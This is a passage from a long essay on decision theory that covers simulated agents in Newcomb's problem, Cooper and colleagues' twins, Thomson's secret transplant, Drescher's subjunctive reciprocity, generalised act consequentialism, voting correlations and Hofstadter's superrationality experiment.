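1. Start with the best policy. Change it very slightly, so that on some observation the agent takes action a a little more often and action b a little less often.
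2. The change matters only in states where she makes that observation. In each of them, its effect is the difference between the value of a and the value of b there, multiplied by the number of times she can expect to be in that state.
3. Two of her choices might change in the same game, but with a small enough change this is too rare to matter. One can therefore assume that she follows the old policy everywhere else.
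4. Under the self-indication assumption, her probability of being in each state is proportional to the same expected number of visits. The total effect of the change is therefore proportional to the advantage that a causal reasoner sees in choosing a over b.
5. If she saw any advantage in a, the slight change would improve the policy. But the policy was already the best, so she sees none.

Readers of Taylor's post pointed out that the economists Piccione and Rubinstein had proved the result in 1997, in a paper about an absent-minded driver who can't remember which junction he has reached. Another reader argued that the best policies also pass an evidential test if the agent assigns probabilities as a halfer does, without giving extra weight to possibilities with more copies of her. An evidential reasoner already treats all her copies as choosing together, so the extra weight would make her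 count the same benefit twice.

The theorem applies to transparent boxes too. Suppose the predictor shows the simulated agent a full box and fills the real one only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000. An agent who expects to take both boxes can infer that the original will never see a full box. If she sees one, she should conclude that she is the simulation, and then she has a causal reason to leave the $1,000. She therefore cannot endorse a policy of taking both. Parfit's hitchhiker could reason similarly if the driver made the forecast by simulating the hitchhiker at the cash machine.

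### Bad policies can pass the same test

Taylor's proof doesn't show that every policy a causal reasoner can endorse is good. If the predictor runs two separate simulations and fills the box only if both take one box, the agent is twice as likely to be a simulation as the original.

If she expects to take one box, she has a strong causal reason to do so, because her choice may be the one that secures the million. But if she expects to take both, she has no reason to change. The other simulation will take both anyway, so the box will be empty whatever she does, and if she is the original she will lose $1,000 by leaving it. There is a third possibility, in which she leaves her choice to a chance device:

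| Policy | Expected winnings | Can she endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Take one box 1 time in 2,000 | $999.75 | Yes |
| Always take both | $1,000 | Yes |

The middle policy is the worst one available to her. It passes because changing it slightly in either direction makes almost no difference.

Taylor compares this to cooperative games, in which players who all want the same thing can settle on a poor arrangement that nobody can improve alone. An updateless reasoner avoids the problem by comparing whole policies and choosing the best. A causal reasoner who expects to take both boxes can see that she would be much richer if all three agents took only one, but she evaluates only her own choice. The theorem permits taking one box but doesn't require it. With a single simulation, the problem doesn't arise because taking one box is the only policy she can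 endorse.

### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the method can work when nobody is running an exact copy. They imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and has to choose twice. If Theodora cooperates both times, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Theodora defects at least once, Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

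Dorothea can choose at random, and she thinks that her own probability of cooperating is evidence about Theodora's. In the first version of the story, she believes that Theodora's choices depend on hers in an S-shaped way:

```
Dorothea cooperates with probability p
Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability  1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³
```

This is the probability one would get if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Theodora chooses twice, so there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Under the self-indication assumption, Dorothea gives herself only a one in seven chance of being the real one. She can then apply the earlier result:

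| How often Dorothea cooperates | Expected utility | Can she endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% of the time | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% of the time | 2.19 | Yes |
| Always | 2.08 | No |

As in the case with two simulations, the best policy passes, and so does the worst.

In the second version, Dorothea takes a drug that has a one in five chance of making her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, her chance of cooperating is 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks this is also the chance that Theodora cooperates on both occasions. Theodora's chance on each occasion is then the square root of 0.8p + 0.1, which no fixed number of simulations can reproduce exactly. Cooper and colleagues say Dorothea can either use more and more simulations to get closer to the true relationship, or find a model that is accurate only for small departures from the policy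 she expects to follow.

They also have a method that doesn't involve simulations, called Generalised Generalised Thirding because it extends a generalised form of the thirder's rule. Dorothea weights each person whose behaviour depends on hers by how sensitive that dependence is, then multiplies the weight by the expected number of times that person will choose. One suitable set of weights gives her a one in six chance of being herself and a five in six chance of being Theodora. Cooperating is then better by 1/6, which agrees with the best policy of always cooperating.

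If the dependence is smooth, the policies Dorothea can endorse are exactly those that no slight change would begin to improve, and these always include the best one. But if the dependence has sudden jumps, the method can fail. For example, a predictor might fill the box only if the agent is certain to take that box alone. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable self-locating beliefs would let a causal reasoner endorse the best policy. To count as reasonable, her beliefs must allow that she might be any exact copy that may exist, and must give no probability to situations that can't arise. They also assume that people who choose at random do so independently each time.

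These results are impressive as mathematics, but it is hard to regard Dorothea's probabilities as beliefs. Theodora isn't running any simulations, and if three imaginary ones fit the facts, so do four, provided Theodora ignores one of them. Dorothea's chance of being real would then be one in nine instead of one in seven, and she could still endorse the same policies. An agent facing Newcomb's predictor can at least look for evidence about whether simulations exist, whereas Dorothea could never find evidence about which of these figures is correct.

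### What does the simulation want?

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that the simulated agent wants the original to be rich. Aaronson told one of his readers that he was assuming this. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which also argues that causal reasoners should take one box, needs the same assumption. Its author admits that the theory may fail on this point, but adds that a designer would at least want to build an agent that behaved this way.

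But a perfect simulation of an ordinary selfish person would want money for itself, and it has nothing to gain from a million dollars in somebody else's box. When Aaronson reused the argument in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated player would find on opening the box, and another suggested that the predictor could end the simulation as soon as the simulated player had chosen.

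Suppose the simulation does end then, so that it gets nothing whatever it chooses. A selfish causal reasoner with a one-half chance of being the simulation calculates that taking one box costs her an expected $500. She no longer has a causal reason to take one box, so she takes both. The correlation between the simulated and real choices is as strong as before, so an equally selfish evidential reasoner who thinks the predictor is perfect still has a reason to take one box. She values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $500, a difference of $499,500.

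Very little concern for the original is enough to restore the causal reason to take only one box. An agent with an even chance of being the simulation needs only to value the original's money more than a thousandth as much as her own. Many people might care that much about someone who shares their whole past, but they would then be acting partly for another person's benefit.

### Twins who don't know which they are

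Each of the two software twins is also uncertain which twin it is, since both have the same program and inputs. This uncertainty doesn't give either of them a causal reason to send the million. Whichever twin it is, sending the million makes the other one rich, and each wants money only for itself.

The answer changes if both of them want money for one particular machine, such as the one that existed before the copying. Each then has a one-half chance of being that machine and a one-half chance of being the other. Sending the million costs the favoured machine $1,000 if the sender is that machine, and gives it $1,000,000 if the sender is the other. Sending is therefore better by $499,500 on average, as in Newcomb's problem. This causal reason to send depends on both having the same beneficiary, and the original twins don't.

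Cooper and colleagues' method gives Dorothea a reason to cooperate only because she considers Dorothea's prison sentence even when she supposes that she might be Theodora. Theodora is self-interested too, and would consider her own sentence instead.

Dorothea also has to ignore what she can see. Cooper and colleagues note that when twins wear different-coloured shoes, a causal reasoner may fail to follow the best policy if she considers only the people she might be, given what she sees. Their method therefore lets her assign some probability to being someone whose shoes are a different colour. But someone who can see that her shoes are red knows she isn't the twin in blue, and a causal reasoner who uses that knowledge will defect.

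## Do acausal reasons forbid wrongdoing that no one will discover?

The agents in these examples have mostly wanted money for themselves. Suppose instead that someone wants as many people as possible to live, and could save several lives by committing a murder nobody will ever discover. The usual causal reasons against murder, such as punishment and lost trust, would be weak or absent. Some writers think acausal reasons would still forbid it.

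### The secret transplant

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a surgeon with five dying patients, each of whom needs a different organ. A healthy young traveller comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon finds that his organs would suit all five. Killing him would save them, and nobody would suspect her if he disappeared. Critics often use the case against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong.

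*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* replies that these critics assume either that the surgeon ignores long-term effects or that she is a causal decision theorist. The first half of the reply is purely causal. If word got out that surgeons did this, people would avoid hospitals until they were nearly dead. Suppose 10,000 people would die as a result. Killing the traveller saves a net four lives, so the surgeon should refuse if the chance of discovery is above 4 in 10,000, and few real surgeons could be confident that it was lower.

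One reader of the post knew a social worker in a similar position. The social worker sometimes saw friends go home with clients he knew were HIV positive, and he said nothing. If people thought that professionals broke confidences, even to save lives, they would stop coming for tests. This reason is causal too, because friends he warned would know that the warning came from him.

Thomson's surgeon is certain that no one would find out if she killed. The post accepts that, under causal decision theory, she should then kill. But under timeless decision theory, the forerunner of functional decision theory, she should refuse. If the theory recommended killing in such cases, other people could work this out and would avoid any hospital whose doctors followed it, even if no one had ever died there this way. The surgeon should therefore ask what would happen if everyone at least as clever as she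 is could deduce what she does in situations like this one.

On this argument, the patients' fear would come from their own reasoning about how such surgeons decide, not from the killing itself. The patients correspond to Newcomb's predictor, and their willingness to come to hospital corresponds to the million dollars.

### Would the patients know?

Several readers doubted that patients could predict surgeons this well. One guessed that far fewer than one person in a thousand has the concepts to wonder which decision theory a doctor follows. Another answered that anyone who wonders how trustworthy doctors are is already imagining how a doctor thinks. Someone also suggested that the few who understood the danger could warn their friends, who would believe them without following the argument.

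These replies don't go far enough. Patients judge doctors by what doctors have visibly done, by professional codes and by how their own doctor treats them. If surgeons had always killed a traveller whenever it was worthwhile, without leaving a trace, this evidence would look the same and patients would trust them just as much. Someone booking a check-up can't predict what a surgeon would secretly do nearly as well as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can predict whether the hitchhiker will pay.

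If patients predict badly, dependence between surgeons makes matters worse. Suppose there will be 1,000 such opportunities, and every surgeon decides as this one does. The killings save 4,000 lives, net of the travellers killed, but if patients work out what surgeons do, 10,000 people die from avoiding hospitals. A surgeon who reasons as if she were choosing for all of them should refuse only if the chance that patients work it out is above 40%. If they never would, the acausal argument favours killing a thousand travellers instead of one.

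Another reader complained that the post ignores the secrecy in Thomson's story, and that taking the example seriously means assuming the surgeon is certain nobody will deduce what she has done. This is partly right. Thomson says only that nobody would connect the surgeon with this disappearance. People could still know that surgeons like her would kill in such cases without knowing that she ever had the chance. But we can easily add that nobody will ever suspect any doctor of being willing to kill in such cases.

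The post concedes that timeless decision theory could recommend killing if the surgeon knew sufficiently more than everyone else, but calls such an advantage implausible for a human. It adds that an updateless surgeon would refuse even then, for the sake of other possible worlds where people do suspect doctors. She would be letting five actual patients die to benefit people in worlds that may not exist, which is at least as hard to accept as losing $1,000,000 to a blackmailer who has already made his mistake.

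Once nobody suspects doctors in general, patients' trust no longer depends on how surgeons decide. The added secrecy removes both the correlation and the causal routes, just as removing retaliation did for the two traders. So the example can't show how much correlation matters by itself, and when the secrecy is complete, the acausal reply doesn't protect the traveller.

The reply also may not explain why people object. A reader asked about a law that let the police openly kill anyone whose organs would save five people, or a doctor who spotted compatible strangers in the street and killed them at home. In both cases hospitals would be no more dangerous than before, yet most people would be just as horrified. Others answered that people would damage their own health to make their organs useless, avoid genetic tests, carry weapons and bribe officials. One reader said he would vote for the law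 if people could judge small risks properly, because everyone would be more likely to be saved by it than killed.

The side effects vary considerably between versions of the case, but the killing is almost equally horrifying in all of them. Killing the traveller is presumably wrong at least partly because of what it does to him, but in the acausal argument his death counts only as one life against five.

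Another reader proposed a simpler repair, which keeps causal reasoning and adds a duty to be honest about what one would do. A patient might ask the surgeon whether she would ever kill him for his organs, and she needs to be able to say no truthfully. This resembles Gauthier's argument about sincere assurances. The repair protects patients only if surgeons expect the question, and the duty of honesty is an extra moral rule that the consequences of a particular lie might not support.

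Critics object that "acausal consequence" is a contradiction in terms, and they are right if a consequence is by definition something an act causes. Defenders answer that their theory is still consequentialist because it ranks options only by how good the world would be. The surgeon's decision doesn't depend on who is right, since she can ask whether patients' trust should count without calling it a consequence. But a defender who gives up the word also gives up the reply to Thomson, because consequentialism in the strict sense would then be the causal kind, which does permit the secret killing.

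### Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity

The computer scientist Gary Drescher hoped to get much more of ethics out of this kind of reasoning. His book *Good and Real* (2006) tries to give ethics a rational foundation in an entirely mechanical universe. Clark, in a review also titled *Good and Real*, explains that the argument relies on a "subjunctive" link between an act and a goal, meaning that the goal would be satisfied if one did the act, even though the act doesn't cause the goal to be satisfied. Clark admits that he did not find this intuitive on a first reading.

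Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk about the same ideas, begins with the distant past. Take a claim about the state of the universe a billion years ago that is true only if that state and the laws of physics guarantee that his right hand is up now. If the universe is deterministic and he would like the claim to be true, he need only raise his hand. Ahmed's bet on the past uses the same link. From there Drescher moves to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays $99 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $100 while the cooperator gets nothing. His argument for cooperating has three steps:

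1. Both players are clever enough to find the right answer, and each knows this about the other.
2. If cooperating is the right answer, both will cooperate and get $99. If defecting is the right answer, both will defect and get $1.
3. Each player can therefore treat the other's choice as varying with her own, much as she can predict someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum herself.

A causal theorist can accept the first two steps. She will say that defecting is the right answer, even though it unfortunately doesn't lead to a better result. The comparison with a sum helps her, because nobody works out 6 + 7 by asking which answer would have the best consequences. Drescher needs the further claim that the right choice is the one that would leave correct reasoners better off if they all made it, and that is close to what he set out to prove.

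He then extends the argument to people who never meet twice, where the person you help needn't be the person who helps you. Suppose stopping for a stranded motorist leaves you worse off by 1, and help is worth 10 to you when you are stranded yourself, which you expect to happen once. Let a be the chance that someone will stop for you given that you stop for others, and b the chance given that you don't. By evidential standards, even if no one learns that you stopped, you should stop if 10a − 1 is greater than 10b, which means that a has to exceed b by more than 0.1.

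Suppose somebody has already rescued you and you will never drive again after today. Both chances are now certainties, so an evidential reasoner drives past the next stranded motorist. Drescher thinks you should still stop. He compares this with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which he would leave the $1,000 even though he can see the million. His argument for reciprocity therefore depends on people being alike and also on choosing as if what you have observed were not settled.

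In a comment on *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, Silas Barta summed up Drescher's principle as saying that you should do what self-interest would make you want everyone in a similar position to do, because if you judged it best, they would too. For example, you shouldn't cheat a business partner even when you could get away with it. If you think cheating is best, your partner is more likely to think so, and if your honesty depends on the risk of getting caught, his probably does too.

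This resembles Kant's rule that you should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that you could also will to be a universal law. Drescher mentions the likeness, along with the Golden Rule. But Kant's law applies to people whatever they want, while Drescher's principle appeals to an agent's own goals and gives her a reason only if other people decide as she does. A woman so rich and healthy that she would never need a stranger's help would have no reason of this kind to give any. Drescher also concedes that his argument assumes perfectly rational people who know that the others are too. He hoped that a weaker link between ordinary people would be enough, but knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question.

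Barta thought the principle would stop the surgeon from killing the traveller, because if she decided to kill, so would others in her position, and the public would come to expect it. But if the public didn't come to expect it, the principle would seem to support the killing. Someone who didn't know which of the six people she was going to be would have a five in six chance of being a patient saved by the killing, so she could selfishly want surgeons to kill in secret, as long as nobody became afraid of hospitals. The business partner is a better example because each partner loses when the other cheats, even if neither finds out.

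### Did selection give us acausal intuitions?

Barta uses Drescher's idea to explain where moral feelings come from. He distinguishes a causal means-end link, in which a choice helps bring about a goal later, from what he calls a subjunctive acausal means-end link. In the second, the choice doesn't cause the goal, but the goal is more likely to be satisfied if the agent is someone who makes that choice. Choosing an ice cream normally involves only the first link. If eating your favourite flavour would shorten a stranger's life, the choice becomes a moral one and involves the second link too, because people whose pleasures might harm you are likely to decide as you do. Following Drescher, Barta suggests that we tend to call people selfish when they respond only to causal links and ethical when they respond to both.

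On Barta's account, natural selection resembles the driver who rescues only hitchhikers who will pay. Parents who wouldn't make sacrifices for their children left few descendants, so almost everyone alive has inherited a tendency to make them. Barta thinks parents might value only themselves, yet be able to make only the kinds of decisions that let their ancestors leave descendants. He admits that parents would behave the same way if they valued their children for the children's own sake, but he prefers his explanation because it assumes less.

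Barta also applies the idea to a puzzle about moral judgement. Psychologists have asked people to judge acts that seem wrong but harm no one. People typically point to some harm, hear that the story rules it out, and then stick to their verdict, saying they just know. Barta argues that they may not be irrational, because if some choices are worth making for the sake of things they don't cause, people with a reliable instinct for those choices would have no later benefit to point to.

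Barta's critics had a simpler explanation, that people care about others and about keeping their word. Natural selection can produce such concerns through ordinary causes. A parent feeds a child, the child survives, and the genes that made the parent affectionate survive in the child. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton extended this explanation to siblings and cousins, without any acausal links.

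The simpler explanation is better. Barta's explanation avoids an assumption about what parents value only by adding a stranger one about how they are able to decide. A parent's choice also can't get her through the filter, because she is alive as a result of what her ancestors did and would still be alive if she neglected her children. Similarly, the man in Schwarz's example already exists when he wonders whether to have children. The two explanations may also differ in what they predict. If concern for others were a way of tracking how people like us behave towards us, it should fade when nobody like us could be in a position to return it. But people look after injured birds and send money to strangers much poorer than themselves.

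One reader of the post suggested some evidence that could favour Barta. People often admire vengeance against a human enemy, who might have been deterred by expecting it, but think Captain Ahab mad for wanting revenge on a whale. However, fiction is weak evidence, and revenge also deters other potential enemies who hear about it, which is ordinary causation.

A different criticism concerns deceivers. Anyone who can fool the driver does better than someone who pays. Suppose drivers recognise a traveller's true intentions only 60% of the time, and a skilled liar looks exactly as honest as an honest person. With the sums used earlier for the hitchhiker:

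```
Honest payer:     0.6 × $999,000    =  $599,400
Ordinary cheat:   0.4 × $1,000,000  =  $400,000
Skilled liar:     0.6 × $1,000,000  =  $600,000
```

The liar ends up $600 better off than the payer. As liars spread, drivers who are better at spotting them do well, and then better liars do, so evolution tends to produce an arms race instead of a settled population of payers. Honest people may still do better if lying convincingly takes a lot of effort. But then people would be honest only where dishonesty tends to show, and in the secret transplant it doesn't.

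The critics also found the account close to tautological, since a filter that only payers can pass leaves only payers by definition. Barta agreed that it makes no difference why they pay. They might be grateful, feel bound in honour, fear hell or just enjoy handing over money. If all these people count as responding to acausal links, then saying that our intuitions track such links only means that we sometimes pay. Barta answered that his real claim was about rationality. The best decision theory for a self-interested agent would give acausal links the same weight as causal ones, without treating each moral feeling as a separate value. That claim is substantial, but the story about evolution doesn't support it, because selection could have left us with useful dispositions that it is irrational to act on, as Parfit thought the islander's was.

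### What if everybody did that?

In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein have a more modest aim than deriving morality from self-interest. They begin with an agent who already wants the best results for everyone and change only her decision theory, so that she takes account of the familiar question "What if everybody did that?"

The philosopher Marcus Singer argued that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, then nobody ought to do it. Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own effects, can't use this argument, because one person's act rarely makes everyone else do the same. Rule consequentialists try to use it by judging acts according to the best set of rules for a society to accept. Brad Hooker assumes that 90% of people accept the rules. He can't assume that everyone does, because rules for deterring and punishing offenders would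 then have drawbacks and no benefit. But there is no obvious reason to pick 90%, and Hooker has said that this worries him. Others have proposed averaging over every level of acceptance, using whichever level suits each code best, or asking which code it would be best to teach.

Greene and Levinstein think these refinements have lost touch with the original question. Someone who asks a litterer "what if everybody did that?" isn't asking about the cost of educating the next generation. Their own theory, generalised act consequentialism, combines a moral measure of how good outcomes are with functional decision theory:

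```
Value(A)  =  sum over states S of
             P(my procedure outputs A  >  S)  ×  moral value of (A and S)
```

Apart from the moral measure, this is the causal formula with the procedure's output in place of the act.

In one of their examples, Jimmy likes DB Cola, a soft drink whose maker runs a mine that is poisoning people nearby. The company would stop only if enough customers boycotted the drink. A causal consequentialist would buy a can, since he would enjoy it and one purchase makes no difference to the mine. A generaliser supposes that everyone who decides as he does will make the same choice. Suppose there are 100,000 such customers, a can is worth 1 to each of them, and closing the mine is worth 1,000,000. As a generaliser, Jimmy should refrain if their joint refusal would raise the chance of closure by more than 10%. If there were only 50 of them, their refusal would hardly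 raise the chance, and he should buy the can.

Evidential decision theory could often give the same advice, but Greene and Levinstein think it generalises in the wrong cases. If Jimmy were already certain that the others were boycotting the drink, his choice would be no evidence about theirs, so as an evidential consequentialist he would no longer have a reason to join in. People who ask "what if everybody did that?" usually want to do their share even when they are certain that others are doing theirs.

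The theory also adapts quickly to new circumstances. If few people visit a beautiful beach, the theory allows visitors to take home a pebble, since everyone can do so without spoiling the beach. If a new road brings crowds, the theory stops allowing this as soon as the agent learns about the crowds. A rule consequentialist has to choose between a simple rule that may be out of date in two generations and a complicated one that is hard to teach.

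Generalising can allow different people to act differently. Umberto is deciding whether to have children. He thinks that about half the population decides as he does, and that there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of that half have children. If everyone who decides as he does had children, that would be too many, so under his theory he should have them only if he is in the top third for wanting them. This is sensible, but it requires more than the formula above. People with different desires face different inputs, so Umberto has to choose a single policy that covers all of them, as in the version of functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

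Greene and Levinstein don't discuss the surgeon, but their theory would tell her to go ahead if every killing stayed secret. One can of cola does no noticeable harm, while a great many keep the mine open. But secret killings don't seem to become harmful in large numbers, since one saves four lives on balance and a thousand save 4,000. They accept that a consequentialist has to resist the urge to condemn an act if the consequences would be best when everyone did it.

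One traveller can vanish without anyone suspecting a doctor, but if a thousand healthy people vanish after check-ups, somebody will notice the pattern. So each surgeon may be right that her own killing would never be discovered, even though together the killings could destroy the public's trust. That makes the secret transplant a free-rider problem. This argument is stronger than the one about patients who deduce a surgeon's decision theory, because patients would only need to follow the news. But it works only if enough surgeons decide alike, and if just three ever faced the choice, their decision theory would permit all three to kill.

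### When are two decisions the same?

A surgeon who wants to kill the traveller could try to make her case unique. A reader of *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* pointed out that no two situations are exactly alike, so she might decide to kill only when the victim is a vagrant with some peculiar feature no other victim will share. Nobody else would face that decision, so there would be nothing to generalise. Describing a decision too broadly also causes trouble. Violent resistance to Hitler may have been right, but violent resistance to any leader one disagrees with would be a terrible policy. Kant's readers face the same difficulty in saying which maxim someone is acting on.

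The post's author replied that two situations belong together if the differences between them don't greatly affect what is at stake. A red baseball cap doesn't change what is at stake in a transplant, but organs that could save a thousand lives would. The first reader thought this was partly circular, since part of the problem is knowing how similar two situations must be before similar decisions have similar results.

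A better answer to the case of the cap is that a surgeon who kills only vagrants in red caps has used a morally irrelevant detail to make herself an exception. Other surgeons who reason this way will find other details, such as a tattoo or an unusual surname. They all share the habit of looking for an excuse, and its results are as bad as if they had all agreed to kill. This deals with invented exceptions, but it doesn't help with two honest people whose reasons overlap only in part.

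Greene and Levinstein deliberately leave this question open. Their theory has a setting, "sim", for how alike two procedures must be before one varies with the other. It can be set so that only exact copies of an agent's procedure vary with hers, so that every decision procedure does, or anywhere in between. They suggest that ethicists choose a setting that fits their moral convictions, and they count this freedom as an advantage, since "everybody" in "what if everybody did that?" seldom means literally everybody.

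This doesn't seem to be an advantage. If we choose the setting to get the verdict that Jimmy shouldn't buy the cola, we can't then use the theory to explain why he shouldn't. Hooker at least had to use the same 90% for every moral question. And when functional decision theorists say that two calculators depend on the same function, they mean this as a fact about the calculators that we can't adjust.

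One can also treat similarity between people as a fact. Greene and Levinstein describe a prisoner's dilemma between Aomame, who follows functional decision theory, and Randolf, who chooses at random between that theory and the causal one. Each player gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose Randolf matches Aomame's choice whenever he follows her theory, and otherwise defects. Her expected payoff is then $5 times the chance that he follows her theory if she cooperates, and $1 if she defects. She should cooperate if that chance is above 20%, whatever anyone thinks about the morality of defecting. Jimmy's decision would depend in the same way on how many customers decide as he does, which he can't learn from the label on the can.

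## How strongly are real people's choices correlated?

An election raises Jimmy's problem on a larger scale. One vote almost never decides the result, so a causal reasoner who dislikes queuing has little reason to vote. But millions of other people face the same decision, some of them reasoning much as she does, and her choice is some evidence about theirs.

### One vote and the votes that go with it

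Arbital uses voting to show that logical and causal decision theories can disagree in ordinary life. On the causal view, a voter should count only what her own ballot might change. On the logical view, she belongs to a cohort of people who decide as she does, and she should ask whether all their votes together are worth what it costs all of them to vote. An evidential reasoner doesn't need to decide who belongs to the cohort. She adds up, for every other voter, how much likelier that person's vote is given hers:

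```
difference for one person  =  P(they vote | she votes) − P(they vote | she stays home)

net extra votes  =  1  +  sum of the differences for her side's supporters
                       −  sum of the differences for the other side's supporters
```

Here is an example with invented figures. Each side has 5 million supporters. An extra vote has a one in a million chance of changing the result, a win is worth $1,000 to a voter, and going to the polls takes time she values at $10.

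| Difference for each supporter | Difference for each opponent | Net extra votes | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 3,001 | $3.00 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 30,001 | $30.00 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | $0.001 |

With a correlation of a tenth of a percentage point, voting is worth 3,000 times as much to a voter as the causal chance of deciding the election, but still less than $10. At one percentage point she should vote, unless her opponents, who are also deciding whether to bother, are as much like her as her own side is. Her choice would then be equally good evidence about both sides, and the correlations would cancel.

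These calculations leave out what voting costs everyone else. A voter who wants the best result for everyone should include the other people's $10, as Arbital's question about the cohort does. Correlation then increases the costs at least as fast as the benefits. Correlation can still give her a reason to vote if votes are worth more together than separately. For example, her party might be 20,000 votes behind, so that one ballot would almost certainly be wasted but 30,000 would win.

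### How much can one choice reveal?

Suppose the voter thinks of herself as a typical supporter of her party and at first considers every turnout rate among its supporters equally likely. If she then learns what n of them will do, then by Laplace's rule of succession, her own choice changes the probability that another supporter will vote by 1/(n + 3).

| Supporters whose choices she knows | Difference for each of the others | Extra votes from 5 million supporters |
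|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | about 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 5,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | about 5 |

In this model, the correlation is large only when she knows very little about other people. If she has seen a good poll, her own choice gives her little further evidence about what others will do. Other knowledge, such as knowing that rain is keeping people at home, can also screen off part of the correlation.

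The model is crude because it treats all supporters as interchangeable. A voter might share her job, her opinions and her habit of reading about decision theory with a few thousand others. Her choice could be much better evidence of theirs than a national poll would be, but a few thousand people rarely decide a national election.

### The voter's illusion

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In one experiment, participants read about an imaginary election and one of two theories about what would decide it. Under the first theory, the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win, so a supporter could take her own decision to vote as a sign that people like her would vote too. Under the second, uncommitted voters would decide the election, so her decision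 was no guide to the result. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but participants who read the first were more likely to say they would vote.

This experiment shows that people reason as if their choices were correlated with other people's, but it didn't measure whether the choices really were correlated. Quattrone and Tversky call the effect the voter's illusion, which is a fair name if participants imagined that they could make others vote. But an evidential theorist would say that those who had read the first theory had a good reason to vote.

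The other experiment makes this defence less attractive. Quattrone and Tversky had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that it was a sign of an unhealthy one. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy. Keeping an arm in cold water does nothing for the heart, so this is much like refusing to smoke because of the lesion. If the same habit of mind leads people both to vote and to endure cold water for no benefit, the fact that it is common is a poor argument for it.

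### Hofstadter's letter

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 20 friends he expected to reason well. As he describes in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he wrote to them and asked each to telephone with a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which would be played against each of the other 19 players. The payoffs were the usual $5, $3, $1 and $0, so each player would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He told them not to consult anyone, not to expect to share the winnings, and to aim only to get as much money as possible for themselves.

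Hofstadter hoped the players would all cooperate, for much the same reason Drescher gives. If reasoning alone settles what to do, everyone who reasons well will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, so the rational choice is to cooperate.

He calls people "superrational" if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so. He thinks they should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. Someone who first gets 49 for the division and then corrects it to 39 changes her mind about which answers are in other people's envelopes, but she doesn't imagine that those answers have changed.

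Hofstadter's argument is open to the same causal objection as Drescher's, but it also makes a prediction about real people that turned out to be wrong. Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. Even a married couple, Dorothy and Peter Denning, chose differently.

The reasons they gave reveal more than the totals. The physicist Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh used himself as a model of the others: he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he guessed that a third of them would cooperate, and he defected because that paid better. Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Brenner's reason was causal, since Hofstadter planned to publish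 the results and defecting could therefore affect Brenner's reputation.

The answers showed some regularity. After seven calls, five people had defected and two had cooperated, which Hofstadter points out would have correctly predicted the final count of 14 to 6. He compares this to forecasting an election from a few towns, which works because similar pressures act on voters everywhere. But a stable split isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If the others cooperate 30% of the time given that a player defects, they would have to cooperate more than 73% of the time given that she cooperates.

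It isn't enough for her to think of herself as typical, either. Under Laplace's rule, a player who knows nothing about the others should think each has a two in three chance of cooperating if she does and a one in three chance if she doesn't:

```
V(cooperate)  =  19 × (2/3 × $3)             =  $38.00
V(defect)     =  19 × (1/3 × $5 + 2/3 × $1)  =  $44.33
```

Suppose instead that some players follow Hofstadter's reasoning and will match her choice, while the rest cooperate 30% of the time whatever she does. By cooperating, she gains $2 from each player who matches her and loses $1.30, on average, from each of the rest. She should cooperate only if at least eight of the other 19 match her. Hofstadter says nearly everyone he wrote to missed his argument, so a well-informed evidential reasoner would have defected too.

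Correlation can also make cooperation harder. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, proposed a game in which 20 people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that all 19 others will hold back. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 88.6% likely to hold back.

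Hofstadter thought the choice was obvious until he noticed what he calls "reverberant doubt". A player who wavers slightly has some reason to think the others are wavering too, which gives her a reason to waver more. She may end up certain that she should push. A causal reasoner can also use this evidence, because she needs to estimate what the others will do, and her own hesitation helps her do that before she chooses.

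### When people know the other player's move

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) describes experiments in which many people defected in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew the other player had defected, and also when they knew the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know which. This seems to violate the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose an option whether or not some fact was true, you should also choose it when you don't know whether it's true.

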